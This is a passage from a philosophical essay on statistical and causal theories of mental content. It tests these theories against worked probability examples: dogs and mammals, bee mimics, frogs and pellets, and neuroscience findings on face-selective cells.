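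Dan Lloyd compared candidates by their backward probabilities. On his theory, as described in Aizawa (1994), *Lloyd's Dialectical Theory of Representation*, a state represents the event that is most probable given that state. This rule also has trouble with "or". Given that DOG has fired, "dog or cat" is more probable than "dog", since it covers the same cases and more. Usher's conditions use the forward probability, so "likely" in his phrase "most likely to have caused it" must be read in the statistical sense of *likelihood*, the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. Without that reading, the phrase sounds like Lloyd's rule.

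Nobody could measure these probabilities in every circumstance a person might meet. Usher replies that only their order matters to the theory, so an experimenter can use a neutral context, assuming that circumstances favoring one candidate balance those favoring another. That assumption is reasonable when the gap is as wide as 80 to 10, but less so when it is 95 to 91, because a slightly different context could reverse the order.

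### Rupert's success rates

Two years before Usher, Rupert proposed a theory with only the forward comparison. He limits it to mental terms for *natural kinds*, roughly the kinds that the sciences recognize, such as gold or tigers. The terms must also be simple, and the person must not have fixed their reference by an intention, such as the intention to use a word the way chemists do. Most of these terms may come from early childhood, and Rupert's best candidate is an infant's term for "object".

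Rupert compares *success rates*. A kind's success rate relative to a term is the number of times its members have caused that term, divided by the number of times they have caused any mental term. Suppose 100 dogs walk past someone who notices only 40 of them, and 36 of those trigger DOG. The forward probability is 0.36, but the success rate is 0.90, because Rupert doesn't count the dogs that caused no thought. A dog that triggers both DOG and MAMMAL counts as a success for each.

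A kind can have a high success rate even if it causes few of the term's occurrences. Rupert guesses that horses might cause only 5 percent of his "horse" thoughts, with the rest coming from conversation or other thoughts. Horses may still have a success rate above 99 percent, because a horse that makes him think of anything nearly always makes him think "horse".

Usher uses the heart to show why the theory compares success rates instead of setting a minimum. A person's heart helps cause all their thoughts, so it has a low success rate relative to any particular term, including "heart". But hearts can still be the referent of "heart" as long as every other kind has a significantly lower rate.

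Restricting the candidates to natural kinds matters more than it may seem to. Suppose the one cat in ten that triggers DOG is always a cat at dusk, and every cat at dusk triggers it. Without the restriction, dogs would fail the trigger condition, because "cats at dusk" have a rate of 100 percent and dogs only 80 percent. Even the combined class "dogs or cats at dusk" has a higher rate than dogs, at 82 percent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* make a similar point about Rupert. Comparing dogs with foxes shows at most that a term doesn't mean "fox", so the term could still mean "dog or fox on a dark night at a distance".

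Rupert excludes such classes before comparing anything. He argues that the theory is meant to explain reference using the kinds found in sciences such as physics and biology, and cats at dusk aren't one of those kinds. A class doesn't qualify just because we can describe it in physical terms. We could list every solid object that has ever shattered a windshield, but no science has laws about that collection. He adds that psychologists can explain more by assuming that people think about horses rather than about horses-or-certain-cows.

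These are decent reasons, but they make the result depend on how many kinds count as scientific. Rupert generously includes any kind that the non-intentional sciences find interesting and useful. To explain how a male chimpanzee might have a simple term for females in heat, he considers counting the overlap of two natural kinds as a further natural kind. He admits this makes him uncomfortable, because someone could combine just the right kinds to get a very high success rate and an absurd referent. Usher's two inequalities don't restrict referents to natural kinds, so his theory needs another way to exclude cats at dusk.

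### What does MAMMAL represent?

Appealing to natural kinds doesn't help with the other state in the table, MAMMAL. Mammals as a class trigger it 91 percent of the time, but dogs trigger it 95 percent of the time, so by the trigger condition MAMMAL doesn't represent mammals. It doesn't represent dogs either, because DOG is a better indicator of them. Nor does it represent cats or cows, which trigger it 90 percent of the time, less often than dogs do. Applied literally, Usher's conditions imply that MAMMAL represents nothing, even though it fires for about nine in ten mammals and never for rocks.

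This isn't a quirk of the numbers. The rate for a class is an average of the rates for its members, weighted by how common they are:

0.91 = (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.90) / 0.50

The rate at which mammals in general trigger the state is an average of the rates for each sort of mammal. Unless those rates are all exactly the same, some sort will trigger the state more reliably than mammals in general do. The same goes for dogs, since Labradors probably trigger DOG more reliably than Chihuahuas do.

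The indicator condition doesn't favor mammals either. In this world DOG never fires unless a mammal is present, so it indicates mammals with a probability of 1, just as MAMMAL does. The condition requires MAMMAL's probability to be strictly higher. If MAMMAL fired by mistake at one rock in a hundred, it would indicate mammals with a probability of about 0.99, and DOG would be the better indicator of mammals.

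Averaging also solves the disjunction problem. "Dog or cat" triggers DOG only 45 percent of the time, because the cats bring the average down, so DOG means "dog" and not "dog or cat". Roche and Sober, in *Disjunction and Distality*, classify probabilistic theories of content by the problems they can handle. They say the theory based on the highest forward probability can handle the disjunction problem, meaning that for at least some probabilities it chooses "X" over both "Y" and "X or Y". But in a world of dogs, cats, cows and rocks, "mammal" covers the same things as "dog or cat or cow", so a rule that rejects every disjunction whose members trigger a concept at unequal rates will also reject "mammal".

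The conditions also have the strange consequence that acquiring one state can change what another represents. If a child has only the MAMMAL state, MAMMAL has no rivals and so automatically passes the indicator condition for dogs. Dogs are also its most reliable trigger, so it represents dogs. Once the child acquires DOG, MAMMAL represents nothing, even though it responds to everything exactly as before.

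Comparing only logically independent candidates, as Roche and Sober do in their own versions of these theories, doesn't fix the trigger condition. "Dog" and "mammal" aren't independent, since a dog has to be a mammal. With dogs, cats and cows excluded for this reason, mammals pass the trigger condition for MAMMAL, but they also pass it for DOG, because 19 percent of mammals trigger DOG and no rocks do. The comparison also still includes many problematic classes that are logically independent of mammals. For example, "furry things in plain view" includes some toys and leaves out whales, and such things would probably trigger a real person's MAMMAL state more reliably than mammals do.

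Rupert noticed a version of this problem. "Stereotypical tigers", those that look most like picture-book tigers, surely trigger "tiger" more reliably than tigers in general. He answers that they aren't a natural kind, and that it is unclear which good psychological explanation requires the term to cover every tiger. His other answer is to loosen the theory so that several kinds can share a term, which also bears on two cases from Artiga and Sebastián.

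### Two colors, and two senses

Artiga and Sebastián object that some states have several referents, and some referents have several states. Usher's conditions allow only one of each.

Artiga and Sebastián use color vision as their example of a state with several referents. The human eye has three types of cone cell, and each adds up the light energy it receives over a broad range of wavelengths. Two surfaces can therefore reflect different mixtures of wavelengths and still produce the same response in all three types. Such pairs are called *metamers*. If colors are ways of reflecting light, as they assume for the example, metamers are different colors that cause the same activity in the visual cortex.

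If one of the two colors, C₁, triggers the cortical state very slightly more often than the other, C₂, the trigger condition implies that the state represents C₁ alone and that a person seeing C₂ misperceives it. Such a difference in frequency could easily arise, since surfaces that match in daylight may not match under a lamp. Artiga and Sebastián think the state is about both colors. They point out that under these conditions nobody could represent C₂, even if only C₁ were more common.

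The mammal problem recurs here, because "C₁ or C₂" has a rate between the rates of its members and so loses to whichever member has the higher rate. A defender could say that the state is about the effect the two surfaces have on the cones, not about ways of reflecting light. But that moves the referent closer to the eye, which is undesirable in a theory of how neurons represent the outside world.

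Their example of several states with one referent is a moving object that a person can both see and hear. One network in the visual cortex and another in the auditory cortex both track the object's path. By the indicator condition, if one network is a better indicator of the path than the other, the worse one doesn't represent it. If they are equally good, neither does.

According to the *intersensory redundancy hypothesis*, people benefit when two senses supply the same information. Artiga and Sebastián quote psychologists who expect matching sounds to help observers perceive that an object is still moving along its path while something hides it. A theory of content on which sight and hearing can't both represent the path rules out the hypothesis by definition, but experiments should decide whether the hypothesis is true.

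This objection doesn't affect Rupert, because he compares only kinds, not terms. Two terms can refer to horses if horses are the most efficient cause of both. A follower of Usher could avoid the objection by dropping the indicator condition, but then MAMMAL would represent dogs. It is hard to see how a theory based on conditional probabilities alone could let two states represent one path but not let two states represent dogs, since in both cases one state is a better indicator than the other.

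### Roughly equal rates

Rupert's change to his theory allows a term to refer to several kinds if their success rates are roughly equal, no other kind has a substantially higher rate, and the kinds below them have substantially lower rates. He has in mind cases like jade, a name people gave to two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. If both trigger JADE about equally well and nothing else comes close, the term refers to both.

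The change gives MAMMAL the right content in the four-thing world. Dogs at 95 percent, mammals at 91 and cats and cows at 90 are roughly equal, while rocks are at 0, so the term refers to all the animals. Dogs and mammals together are just the mammals, since the dogs were already among them. Rupert makes this point about tigers, in reply to the worry that it is odd for a term to refer to "tigers and mammals". He then takes the term's content to be the kind shared by all and only the animals it refers to, which is "mammal".

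This works only while the rates stay close. Suppose the person is a city dweller who thinks of cows as mammals just 30 percent of the time. The rate for mammals as a class drops to 55 percent, while dogs stay at 95 and cats at 90. The top group then contains only dogs and cats, so MAMMAL would mean "dog or cat". It seems more natural to say that this person often fails to recognize a cow as a mammal.

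Rupert describes a similar case, in which some sorts of dog reliably trigger a person's "dog" term and others hardly ever do. Success rates alone would limit the term to the sorts that trigger it reliably. He suggests that the person may intend "dog" to cover whatever natural kind all these animals belong to, and that a further principle could take this intention into account. Adults may well do this, but such an intention already has content, so it isn't available for the early terms that Rupert thinks success rates have to explain.

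Artiga and Sebastián consider extending the amendment to both of Usher's conditions by replacing "greater than" with "greater than or equal to". They argue that this won't help enough, because many ambiguous or redundant representations have unequal probabilities. And when the probabilities are equal, that may be because the person regularly makes a mistake.

The second reason seems to me the more serious one, so an example may help.

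One person might apply JADE equally often to jadeite and nephrite, while another applies GOLD equally often to gold and pyrite ("fool's gold"). All the probabilities could be the same in both cases, yet JADE refers to both minerals, whereas GOLD refers only to gold and the second person often misapplies it. Artiga and Sebastián's own example is a predator that confuses harmless flies with bees. They conclude that statistical dependence alone can't distinguish an ambiguous state from one that is often wrong.

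"Roughly equal" also needs a numerical threshold to settle whether, for example, 95 and 85 percent qualify. Yet comparative theories became attractive partly because they did away with thresholds, and Usher's abstract describes a scheme that "does not rely on arbitrary criteria".

### Counting the silences

The trigger condition ignores how often a state fires when the candidate is absent. Take MAMMAL again. When the person meets something other than a dog, MAMMAL still fires 40 percent of the time. When the person meets something other than a mammal, it never fires. That is surely part of why we want to say it represents mammals, and average mutual information, which counts the silences too, takes it into account. These are the averages for the four-thing world:

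| State | "Dog or not" | "Mammal or not" |
|---|---|---|
| DOG | 0.27 bits | 0.10 bits |
| MAMMAL | 0.09 bits | 0.78 bits |

The average now matches each state to the right animals, by a wide margin for MAMMAL. It also helps with metamers. If C₁ and C₂ each make up a tenth of what a person sees and trigger the state at rates of 0.90 and 0.88, and nothing else triggers it, then the state shares 0.58 bits of information with whether the person sees either C₁ or C₂, but only 0.21 bits with whether the person sees C₁.

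However, the average measures only how well the state separates mammals from rocks, regardless of which makes it fire. Everything in this world that isn't a mammal is a rock, so "rock or not" is the same yes-or-no question as "mammal or not", and MAMMAL shares 0.78 bits with each. We can fix this by requiring that the referent raise the probability of firing. We could also use the correlation coefficient, which Roche and Sober consider as a basis for such theories. It is about +0.91 between MAMMAL and mammals, −0.91 between MAMMAL and rocks, and +0.33 between MAMMAL and dogs.

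Base rates are harder to deal with. Suppose dogs fall to 2 encounters in 1,000 and cats rise to 198, with cows and rocks as before. DOG still fires at 80 percent of dogs and 10 percent of cats. But because dogs are now so rare, it shares only 0.007 bits with "dog or not", compared with 0.028 bits with "mammal or not". Judged by the average, the shortage of dogs has changed what the state is about, although the trigger condition still favors dogs over mammals.

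The average also tends to be higher for more detailed questions. The question "Is it a dog, a cat, a cow or a rock?" shares 0.778 bits with MAMMAL, against 0.776 for "mammal or not". The difference is tiny, but dividing a variable's values more finely can never reduce its average mutual information with a state. So if the candidates include questions with many possible answers, ranking them by this average will never put a coarser question above a finer version of it.

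In *How Informational Teleosemantics Works*, Heemskerk (2024) nonetheless defends a theory he calls maxMI, which is built on the average. It treats representations and items in the environment as variables with a range of values, and takes a representation's content to be the item with which it shares the most mutual information. He argues that neuroscientists who study how people recognize faces and objects already assume this theory in their methods. His toy example compares the distance between a face's eyes, the distance between its ears and the width of its mouth, each with six possible values. Such variables suit cells that respond by degrees, like the blowfly's H1, better than a simple contrast between dogs and everything else does.

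Other philosophers use a weaker measure. Heemskerk reports that Nicholas Shea requires only that a state change the probability of some condition in the world, by any amount, and then identifies the content by the condition's role in explaining successful behavior. One of Shea's reasons is that the item with the most mutual information may not be the one that explains why the behavior succeeds. Heemskerk replies that Shea wants to explain why an organism came to have a representation, while maxMI is meant for explaining how a capacity such as face recognition works now.

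Heemskerk admits only variables that could help explain the capacity to which the state contributes, because there may be infinitely many ways to combine colors, lines and shapes into candidates. If MAMMAL helps a person tell animals from objects, "mammal or not" is an obvious candidate, and there may be no reason to admit the four-way question. Excluding that question depends on a claim about what the state does for the person, not on the probabilities. Two theorists who disagree about that claim could therefore accept every number in the tables and still disagree about what MAMMAL represents.

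## Bees and their mimics: can a state be wrong most of the time?

The drone fly *Eristalis tenax* is harmless, but it looks and flies like a honeybee, so predators that avoid bees tend to avoid it too. Biologists call this Batesian mimicry. If the mimics outnumber the bees, flies will trigger a predator's "bee" state more often than bees do. Artiga and Sebastián use this case to argue that statistical theories can't accommodate some states that are wrong more often than right.

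They suppose that the state, which we can call BEE, fires at 60 percent of bees and at 60 percent of drone flies. Bees make up 40 percent of the predator's encounters and drone flies the other 60 percent. BEE then fires on 0.6 of all occasions, and Bayes' rule gives:

P(bee|BEE) = 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.6 = 0.4

P(drone fly|BEE) = 0.6 × 0.6 / 0.6 = 0.6

So if BEE means "bee", it is wrong three times out of five.

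However, the chance of a bee was 0.4 before the state fired, and it is still 0.4 afterward. In a world with only these two insects, BEE therefore carries zero bits of information about which one is present.

The state is more useful when the predator also meets other insects. Suppose it meets 400 bees, 600 drone flies and 1,000 beetles, and beetles never trigger BEE. When BEE fires, the probability that the insect is a bee doubles from 0.2 to 0.4, and the probability that it is a drone fly doubles from 0.3 to 0.6. The predator learns that the insect is one of the two lookalikes, but still learns nothing about which.

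A tie at 60 percent fails Usher's trigger condition, so BEE represents neither insect. Artiga and Sebastián add that bees might even trigger BEE less reliably than drone flies do. When mimics are common, most bee-looking insects are safe to eat, so predators can benefit from risking an attack. Looking like a bee then protects bees less, and they might evolve to look less typical. Drone flies would then trigger BEE more reliably, and under Usher's condition BEE would represent drone flies.

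### Why "bee", and not "drone fly"?

Artiga and Sebastián think the state means "bee", or something like "dangerous animal", because its content should explain what the predator does. When BEE fires, the predator leaves the insect alone, which would be hard to explain if the state meant "drone fly", since drone flies are harmless food.

This is a good argument against "drone fly", but a weaker one for "bee", because "dangerous animal" explains the avoidance at least as well. It also relies on the fact that bees sting, which is not part of the probabilities. If the flies were dangerous and the bees harmless, all the probabilities could stay the same, but the same reasoning would support "drone fly". A theory based only on how often each insect triggers the state could not distinguish these two cases.

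A defender of the statistical approach could accept the odd result. According to Artiga and Sebastián, Rupert seems to do so when he discusses how females of certain species choose mates. He suggests that if the state that guides the choice correlates better with males of another species, it might represent those males. Artiga and Sebastián object that it would be hard to explain the females' behavior, or why the mechanism exists, unless the state represented males of their own species.

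Another reply is that BEE represents whatever appearance the two insects share, so its content is "bee-looking thing". The predator is then right about every drone fly, so there is no frequent error to explain. Artiga and Sebastián think this is plausible only for simple animals. People can think about bees, not just things that look like bees, even though someone who lives among drone flies might apply the concept mostly to flies.

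But the human example is less damaging to statistical theories than it looks. A person who catches a drone fly can count its wings (it has two, and a bee has four) and will then stop calling it a bee. If we include such close inspections, bees trigger the person's bee concept more reliably than drone flies do, even if flies trigger it more often. A predator that can't tell the two apart under any conditions is the difficult case, but "bee-looking thing" is a fairly natural description of what its state represents.

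### Killing the bees

Artiga and Sebastián object more generally that statistical theories make content depend on how common things are. They say it is as if one could change what an animal's state is about by killing some bees.

To test this, suppose instead that BEE fires at 80 percent of bees, 60 percent of drone flies and nothing else. At first the predator meets 200 bees, 200 drone flies and 600 other insects. Then a disease kills nine out of ten bees, leaving 20, while everything else stays the same.

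| Measure | Bee, before | Drone fly, before | Bee, after | Drone fly, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(BEE given insect) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| P(insect given BEE) | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Pointwise mutual information | 1.5 bits | 1.1 bits | 2.3 bits | 1.9 bits |
| Average mutual information with "this insect or not" | 0.22 bits | 0.08 bits | 0.04 bits | 0.28 bits |

The forward probabilities and pointwise mutual information keep the same order, as they did when dogs became rare in the earlier examples. The other two measures switch from ranking bees first to ranking drone flies first.

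The charge is therefore correct for a theory like Lloyd's, on which a state represents whatever is most probable given the state. It also applies to theories that rank candidates by average mutual information, as Heemskerk's does, unless some further rule excludes drone flies. (If "bee or drone fly" is also a candidate, it has the highest average both times, at 0.50 bits and then 0.39.) But the charge doesn't apply to Rupert's success rates or Usher's trigger condition, because one bee's death doesn't affect how reliably the next bee triggers the state.

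Usher's indicator condition compares backward probabilities to find which of the predator's states is the best sign of a bee. Killing bees makes every state a worse sign of a bee but doesn't change their order. Changing the numbers of other insects can. Suppose two states each fire at 80 percent of bees, but the first also fires at 60 percent of drone flies and the second at 60 percent of wasps. If drone flies are rarer than wasps, the first state is the better sign of a bee. A boom in drone flies could make the second state the better sign, and the first would then stop representing bees.

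The example also shows that the trigger condition does allow a state to be wrong most of the time. After the disease, bees account for only 12 percent of BEE's firings, yet they are still its most reliable trigger. For false firings to outnumber correct ones, drone flies have to outnumber bees by more than the ratio of the two triggering rates, which here is four to three. (Artiga and Sebastián print this requirement the wrong way around, with the referent more common than its rivals.)

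So frequent error isn't a problem in itself for forward comparisons. They fail when a mimic triggers the state at least as reliably as a bee does, which can happen even if mimics are rare.

### Eliasmith's bird

Eliasmith had already considered frequent error, citing the philosopher Ruth Millikan's point that correct representation may be the exception. An animal that badly needs to avoid predators may do well with a predator state that is usually a false alarm. His example is a bird with a "cat" state.

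In an appendix, he writes *x* for the probability that a cat triggers the state and *y* for the probability that a non-cat does. He measures the state's dependence on each by dividing *x* and *y* by the state's overall probability of firing. As with Usher's trigger condition, the divisor cancels when the two are compared, so the state counts as being about cats whenever *x* is greater than *y*, no matter how rare cats are. Suppose *x* is 0.9, *y* is 0.6 and one encounter in a hundred is with a cat. Cats then cause only about one in 67 of the state's firings, but by this test the state is still about cats.

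Eliasmith calls these ratios mutual information, but they are pointwise mutual information without the logarithm. His theory avoids the objection about killing bees if "statistical dependence" means this ratio. If it means average mutual information, the objection applies to his theory as much as to Heemskerk's.

The proof also divides the world into cats and non-cats, which makes the test very easy to pass. In the world with 1,000 beetles, bees pass because they trigger BEE 60 percent of the time, compared with 22.5 percent for non-bees. But drone flies also pass, because they trigger it 60 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for everything else. The test shows only that bees trigger the state more often than everything else does on average. Bees and drone flies tie again when compared directly.

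Sober, Shapiro and Roche, in *Misrepresentation is not a Problem for Correlational Theories of Meaning*, note that if a belief's content is whatever correlates positively with it, misrepresentation is obviously possible. That seems right, since a positive correlation allows many exceptions. But BEE correlates positively with both bees and drone flies, so such a theory needs another way to choose between them.

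### Wrong by whose standard?

Eliasmith also distinguishes three standards for error. *Personal* misrepresentation is doing worse than one could have done with the same skills and experience, as when someone calls a dog brown but would call it black in better light. *Social* misrepresentation is a departure from what relevant other people would say. *Absolute* misrepresentation is a departure from how things really are. A representation can fail any one of these standards and meet the others.

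He applies them to someone who can't tell dogs from cats and calls them all dogs. When this person calls a cat a dog, they make a social error, because the states of people around them depend on dogs and cats separately, but not a personal one, because they couldn't do any better. He also imagines a liquid that looks just like water but has a different chemical makeup. Before anyone knew chemistry, a person who took it for water would have made only an absolute error, since they were wrong only by a standard that later observers could apply.

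On this account, a predator that can never tell bees from drone flies doesn't personally misrepresent a drone fly. Its state covers both insects, which Eliasmith thinks is harmless. The predator doesn't need the "or" that we use to describe what the state covers, much as people who have never heard of jadeite and nephrite need only the word "jade". We also wouldn't hold an animal responsible for a mistake it couldn't avoid.

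This is reasonable, but it gives up the claim Artiga and Sebastián wanted to save, that the predator itself is making a mistake. The absolute standard could restore that claim, since an entomologist can tell the insects apart. But the entomologist has separate states for bees, drone flies and presumably insects in general, and the theory needs a rule for which of them sets the standard for the predator's state. When a person misuses the word "bee", the shared word determines which of the expert's states sets the standard, but predators and entomologists share no words.

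Eliasmith's view that error comes in degrees doesn't help much either. A drone fly has a bee's size, colors and style of flight, so a predator that takes it for a bee is right about most of the fly's properties. Its main mistake is about the sting, which is the property that matters most to the predator. To count this as a serious error, we have to give danger more weight than color. Eliasmith mentions that the standard might be what is good enough to help the animal survive, but that goes beyond statistical dependence.

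### Can anyone specify "all stimulus conditions"?

The triggering rates used so far were assumptions. For Eliasmith they are rates over all stimulus conditions, and the choice of conditions can change which insect the state statistically depends on most.

Suppose that up close a predator's BEE state fires at 90 percent of bees and 30 percent of drone flies, while from a distance it fires at 50 percent of bees and 60 percent of drone flies. If half of all views are close, the overall rates are 70 percent for bees and 45 percent for drone flies. If only a tenth are close, the rate is higher for drone flies, at 57 percent against 54 percent for bees. The forward comparison therefore depends on how common close and distant views are, though not on how common each insect is. A predator that started hunting from farther away could change what its state is about even if the insect populations stayed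 the same.

Eliasmith treats the probabilities as real features of the world, so showing a retina nothing but dogs wouldn't make dogs the thing it correlates with most. An experimenter therefore can't change the content by choosing odd stimuli, but a change in the animal's own habits could still change it.

He offers two ways to define a stimulus condition. The first is the rule already applied to the blowfly, that conditions change with physical variables such as distance or lighting. He acknowledges that a change in the conditions may be hard to separate from a change in the object, and notes that nobody can gradually morph a dog into a cat to find the boundary. To solve this, he borrows kinds from sciences such as biology and holds an object's biological properties fixed while the conditions vary. The second way is to leave the definition to the scientists who already use the term in their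 experiments.

Borrowing from biology works well if the candidate contents are "bee" and "drone fly". But if the candidate is "bee-looking thing", an insect's species is another condition that can vary, like the light. We have to decide what kind of thing the state might be about before we can separate the object from the conditions.

The general hypothesis can still hold despite this difficulty. "All stimulus conditions" could mean every situation in the animal's normal life, weighted by how often it occurs, which we can describe without knowing the state's content. The difficulty is greater for Eliasmith's account of error, which compares a state's dependence in general with its dependence under the present conditions. To make that comparison, we have to separate the object from the conditions, and where we separate them depends on which candidate we take to be the state's content.

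### When the odds change

Isaac (2018), in *The Semantics Latent in Shannon Information*, treats the natural meaning of a signal as a list of numbers, one for each possible event, showing how much the signal raises or lowers that event's probability. Each number is the pointwise mutual information between the signal and the event. Smoke has large positive entries for fire and danger and a negative one for thunderstorms, and Isaac doesn't choose a single event as its referent.

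If damp grass smolders and gives off smoke without a fire, the smoke isn't in error on this view, because it indicated only that fire had become more probable, which was true. BEE likewise raises the probability of a bee and of a drone fly, and it is right about both whichever insect turns up. Isaac discusses a similar case in fireflies. Females of the genus *Photuris* copy the mating signals of *Photinus* females and eat the *Photinus* males that respond. The signal makes both a mate and a predator more probable. The philosopher Brian Skyrms called such a signal a kind of "half-truth".

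Isaac looks for real error in changes over time. Shannon's theory assumes that a source is *ergodic*, which here means roughly that its probabilities are stable and match long-run frequencies. If the probabilities change, a signal whose content comes from the old ones may misrepresent the new ones.

Suppose an island has bees and beetles but no drone flies, so a bee is certain to be present when BEE fires. When drone flies arrive, the probability of a bee given BEE drops to 0.4. At first the state greatly overstates the chance of a bee, which is an error by Isaac's standard. But if the new frequencies last, they presumably become part of the state's content, and the error disappears even though the predator still avoids harmless flies. Isaac's idea therefore explains error better for newly arrived mimics than for ones that have fooled predators for thousands of years. He doesn't say how long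 the content takes to change, and leaves a full analysis to future work.

It does suit an example from *Use and usability* (2026), a paper on concepts of representation. Someone who puts on prism glasses that flip the visual image will at first reach left for an object on the right, and it seems natural to say that their visual system misrepresents where things are. Flipping the image loses no information, so their visual states depend on the scene just as strongly as anyone else's, and the reason to call this an error comes from the change over time rather than the amount of dependence. A state that went with objects on the left for the person's whole life now goes with objects on the right.

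A theorist who wants a single referent could keep only the largest entry in Isaac's list. The state would then be about the event whose *surprise* it reduces most, where an event's surprise is −log₂ of its probability. After the disease in the earlier example, BEE reduces the surprise of a bee by 2.3 bits and that of a drone fly by 1.9, so it is about bees even though it is wrong 88 percent of the time. But these are the pointwise values from the table, so they rank the insects just as the forward probabilities do. If both insects were equally likely to trigger the state, the reductions would be equal. If bees evolved to look less typical, the state would be about drone flies.

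### Frogs and pellets

Roche and Sober's *Hypotheses that Attribute False Beliefs* shows how evolution can leave an animal with a state that is usually wrong, using a frog that meets both flies and BB pellets. A cautious frog has one belief for both, "fly or pellet", which is never false, but it eats whatever triggers the belief, including every pellet. A riskier frog has separate beliefs for flies and pellets and sometimes mixes them up, but it eats only what it takes to be a fly.

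Let *b* be the benefit of eating a fly and *c* the cost of eating a pellet. Let e₁ be the probability that the risky frog takes a fly for a pellet, and e₂ the probability that it takes a pellet for a fly. The risky frog does better when:

c × P(pellet) × (1 − e₂) > b × P(fly) × e₁

The left side is what the frog saves by refusing pellets, and the right side is what it loses by refusing flies. In one example, pellets make up five-eighths of encounters and flies one-eighth, and eating a pellet loses the frog 80 units while eating a fly gains it 2. If the frog gets 40 percent of each wrong, it saves an average of 30 units per encounter and loses only 0.1. Yet when it believes "fly", a fly is present only 23 percent of the time. Flies still trigger that belief more reliably than pellets do, 60 percent of the time against 40, so by the forward comparison, too, the belief is about flies and is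 usually false.

With these payoffs, the risky frog would come out ahead even with error rates of 99 percent. But at those rates, nearly every pellet and almost no fly would trigger its "fly" belief, and the main reason for calling it a belief about flies would be that the frog eats when it has the belief. Roche and Sober allow that the risky strategy may require error rates below 50 percent.

They also suggest how a scientist might test claims about content, by treating them as statistical models of what causes a state. They assume, for the sake of argument, that a state means whatever raises its probability when other causes stay fixed. They then score each model with the Akaike Information Criterion (AIC), which estimates how well it will predict new data:

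AIC = log P(data | best-fitting version of the model) − number of adjustable parameters

The subtraction penalizes complicated models, which can fit the chance features of one set of data and then predict the next set badly. "Flies only" and "flies or pellets" each have one adjustable parameter, so whichever fits better is chosen. If flies trigger the state often and pellets only occasionally, "flies only" will be chosen, which implies that the frog is wrong about the pellets.

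With Artiga and Sebastián's numbers, though, "bees or drone flies" fits far better than "bees only", because drone flies trigger the state exactly as often as bees do. If the rates differed slightly, say 60 percent for bees and 62 percent for drone flies, the result would depend on how much data the scientist had. AIC would typically favor a single rate for both insects after about 1,000 encounters with them, but a separate rate for each after 10,000.

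It would be strange if the content of a predator's state depended on how long someone had watched the predator. Roche and Sober avoid this problem because they ask what counts as evidence for a claim about content and leave open what makes such a claim true. But even as a guide to evidence, the method doesn't support "bee" here. Both the one-rate and two-rate models treat drone flies as a cause of the state, so on Roche and Sober's working assumption neither implies that the predator is wrong about the flies.

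## Face-selective cells: why the face and not the light?

Saying that a predator's state is about "bee-looking things" and not bees moves its referent one step closer to the animal, and there is no obvious reason to stop there. The predator detects bee-looking things by the light they reflect, and its later neurons detect that light through the activity of earlier ones, so the state might be about the bee-looking things, the light or the earlier activity. Yet neuroscientists say that certain cells in the visual system represent faces. They have recorded from these cells and stimulated them, so faces are a good test of whether a statistical theory can place a referent out in the world.

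### Finding the cells

In monkeys, face-selective cells, which Robert Desimone discussed in a 1991 article, lie in the temporal lobe, late in the brain's pathway for recognizing objects. According to *Toward a unified model of face and object recognition*, the farther along this pathway a cell lies, the larger the area of the visual field it responds to and the better it tolerates changes in an object's position and size. A face that moves or shrinks sends its light to different parts of the retina, so a cell that keeps firing isn't just responding to the light at one spot.

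*The neurons that mistook a hat for a face* (2020) shows how strong the preference can be. The researchers located face-selective patches in two rhesus monkeys with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in the blood's oxygen. They implanted arrays of 32 electrodes in the patches and showed the monkeys pictures of faces, hands, bodies and other objects. Every site that responded to pictures responded most to faces. An index measured the preference:

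(response to faces − response to other images) / (response to faces + response to other images)

An index of 0 means no preference, and 1 means a response to faces alone. In the patch they recorded from in both animals, the averages were 0.63 and 0.64. An index of that size means the response to faces is about four and a half times as strong as the response to other images.

Kanwisher, McDermott and Chun (1997), in *The Fusiform Face Area*, used fMRI to look for a similar preference in people. In 12 of 15 subjects, part of the fusiform gyrus, a ridge on the underside of the brain, was significantly more active when they viewed faces than when they viewed assorted common objects. Faces differ from other objects in many ways, so a single comparison can mislead. The researchers therefore located the region in each person and ran new tests on it. It also responded more to intact faces than to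 scrambled ones, and more to faces than to houses or hands.

All these results show forward dependence, but not how probable a face is when the cells fire in ordinary life.

Pictures raise another problem, because a photograph of a face isn't a face but still activates the cells. Yet when Duyck, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *Color Tuning of Face-Selective Neurons in Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex*, showed monkeys photographs of faces that varied in color but not in brightness, face-selective cells responded only weakly. The cells seem to need light with the right pattern of brightness.

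### Stimulating the cells

Recordings can't show whether the rest of the brain does anything with a cell's activity. Schalk, Kapeller and colleagues (2017), in *Facephenes and rainbows*, were able to test this in a neurosurgery patient who had strips of electrodes along his fusiform gyri for medical reasons. They recorded from the electrodes and found several neighboring sites that responded much more strongly to faces and a nearby site that responded more to color. Then they passed current through individual sites while he looked at various objects. When they stimulated the face area, he reported seeing an illusory face, whatever he was looking at. Stimulating color sites made him see rainbows. He reported no other change in the objects.

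This is evidence of use, because the activity changed what the patient saw. It also suggests that the brain doesn't use everything the activity depends on. Earlier analyses of fMRI patterns had shown that regions that respond most to one category often carry information about others. If the patient's brain had relied on the face area to see ordinary objects, we would expect stimulation to change how they looked. Schalk and colleagues therefore warn against assuming that all the information scientists can decode from the brain affects behavior. But the evidence comes from one patient, who might have missed a small change.

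Stimulation had a different effect in 2012, when Josef Parvizi tried it on a patient who was looking at him. "Your nose got saggy and went to the left," the patient said, according to Science News' *Study gives a jolt to brain researchers seeking to understand face blindness*. That patient saw real faces distort but reported no illusory ones. Discover's *Facephenes* points out that Schalk and colleagues say little about this difference, except that the earlier study hadn't systematically tested how stimulation affects seeing things other than faces. Previous work had shown that disrupting the face area impairs face perception, and the newer result shows that activating it can be enough to make someone see a face that isn't there.

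In monkeys, there seems to be a clearer difference between what the cells' firing depends on and what the animal uses it for. Researchers can tell from the firing of a monkey's face-selective cells which human face it is looking at. But a commentary on *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain* points out that monkeys lack humans' expertise at recognizing individual faces. Destroying, on both sides of the brain, the main region where researchers record these cells barely affects how well a monkey recognizes individual faces, but it severely impairs the monkey's ability to tell where another animal is looking. The cells may carry information about identity that the monkey hardly uses, alongside information about gaze that it needs.

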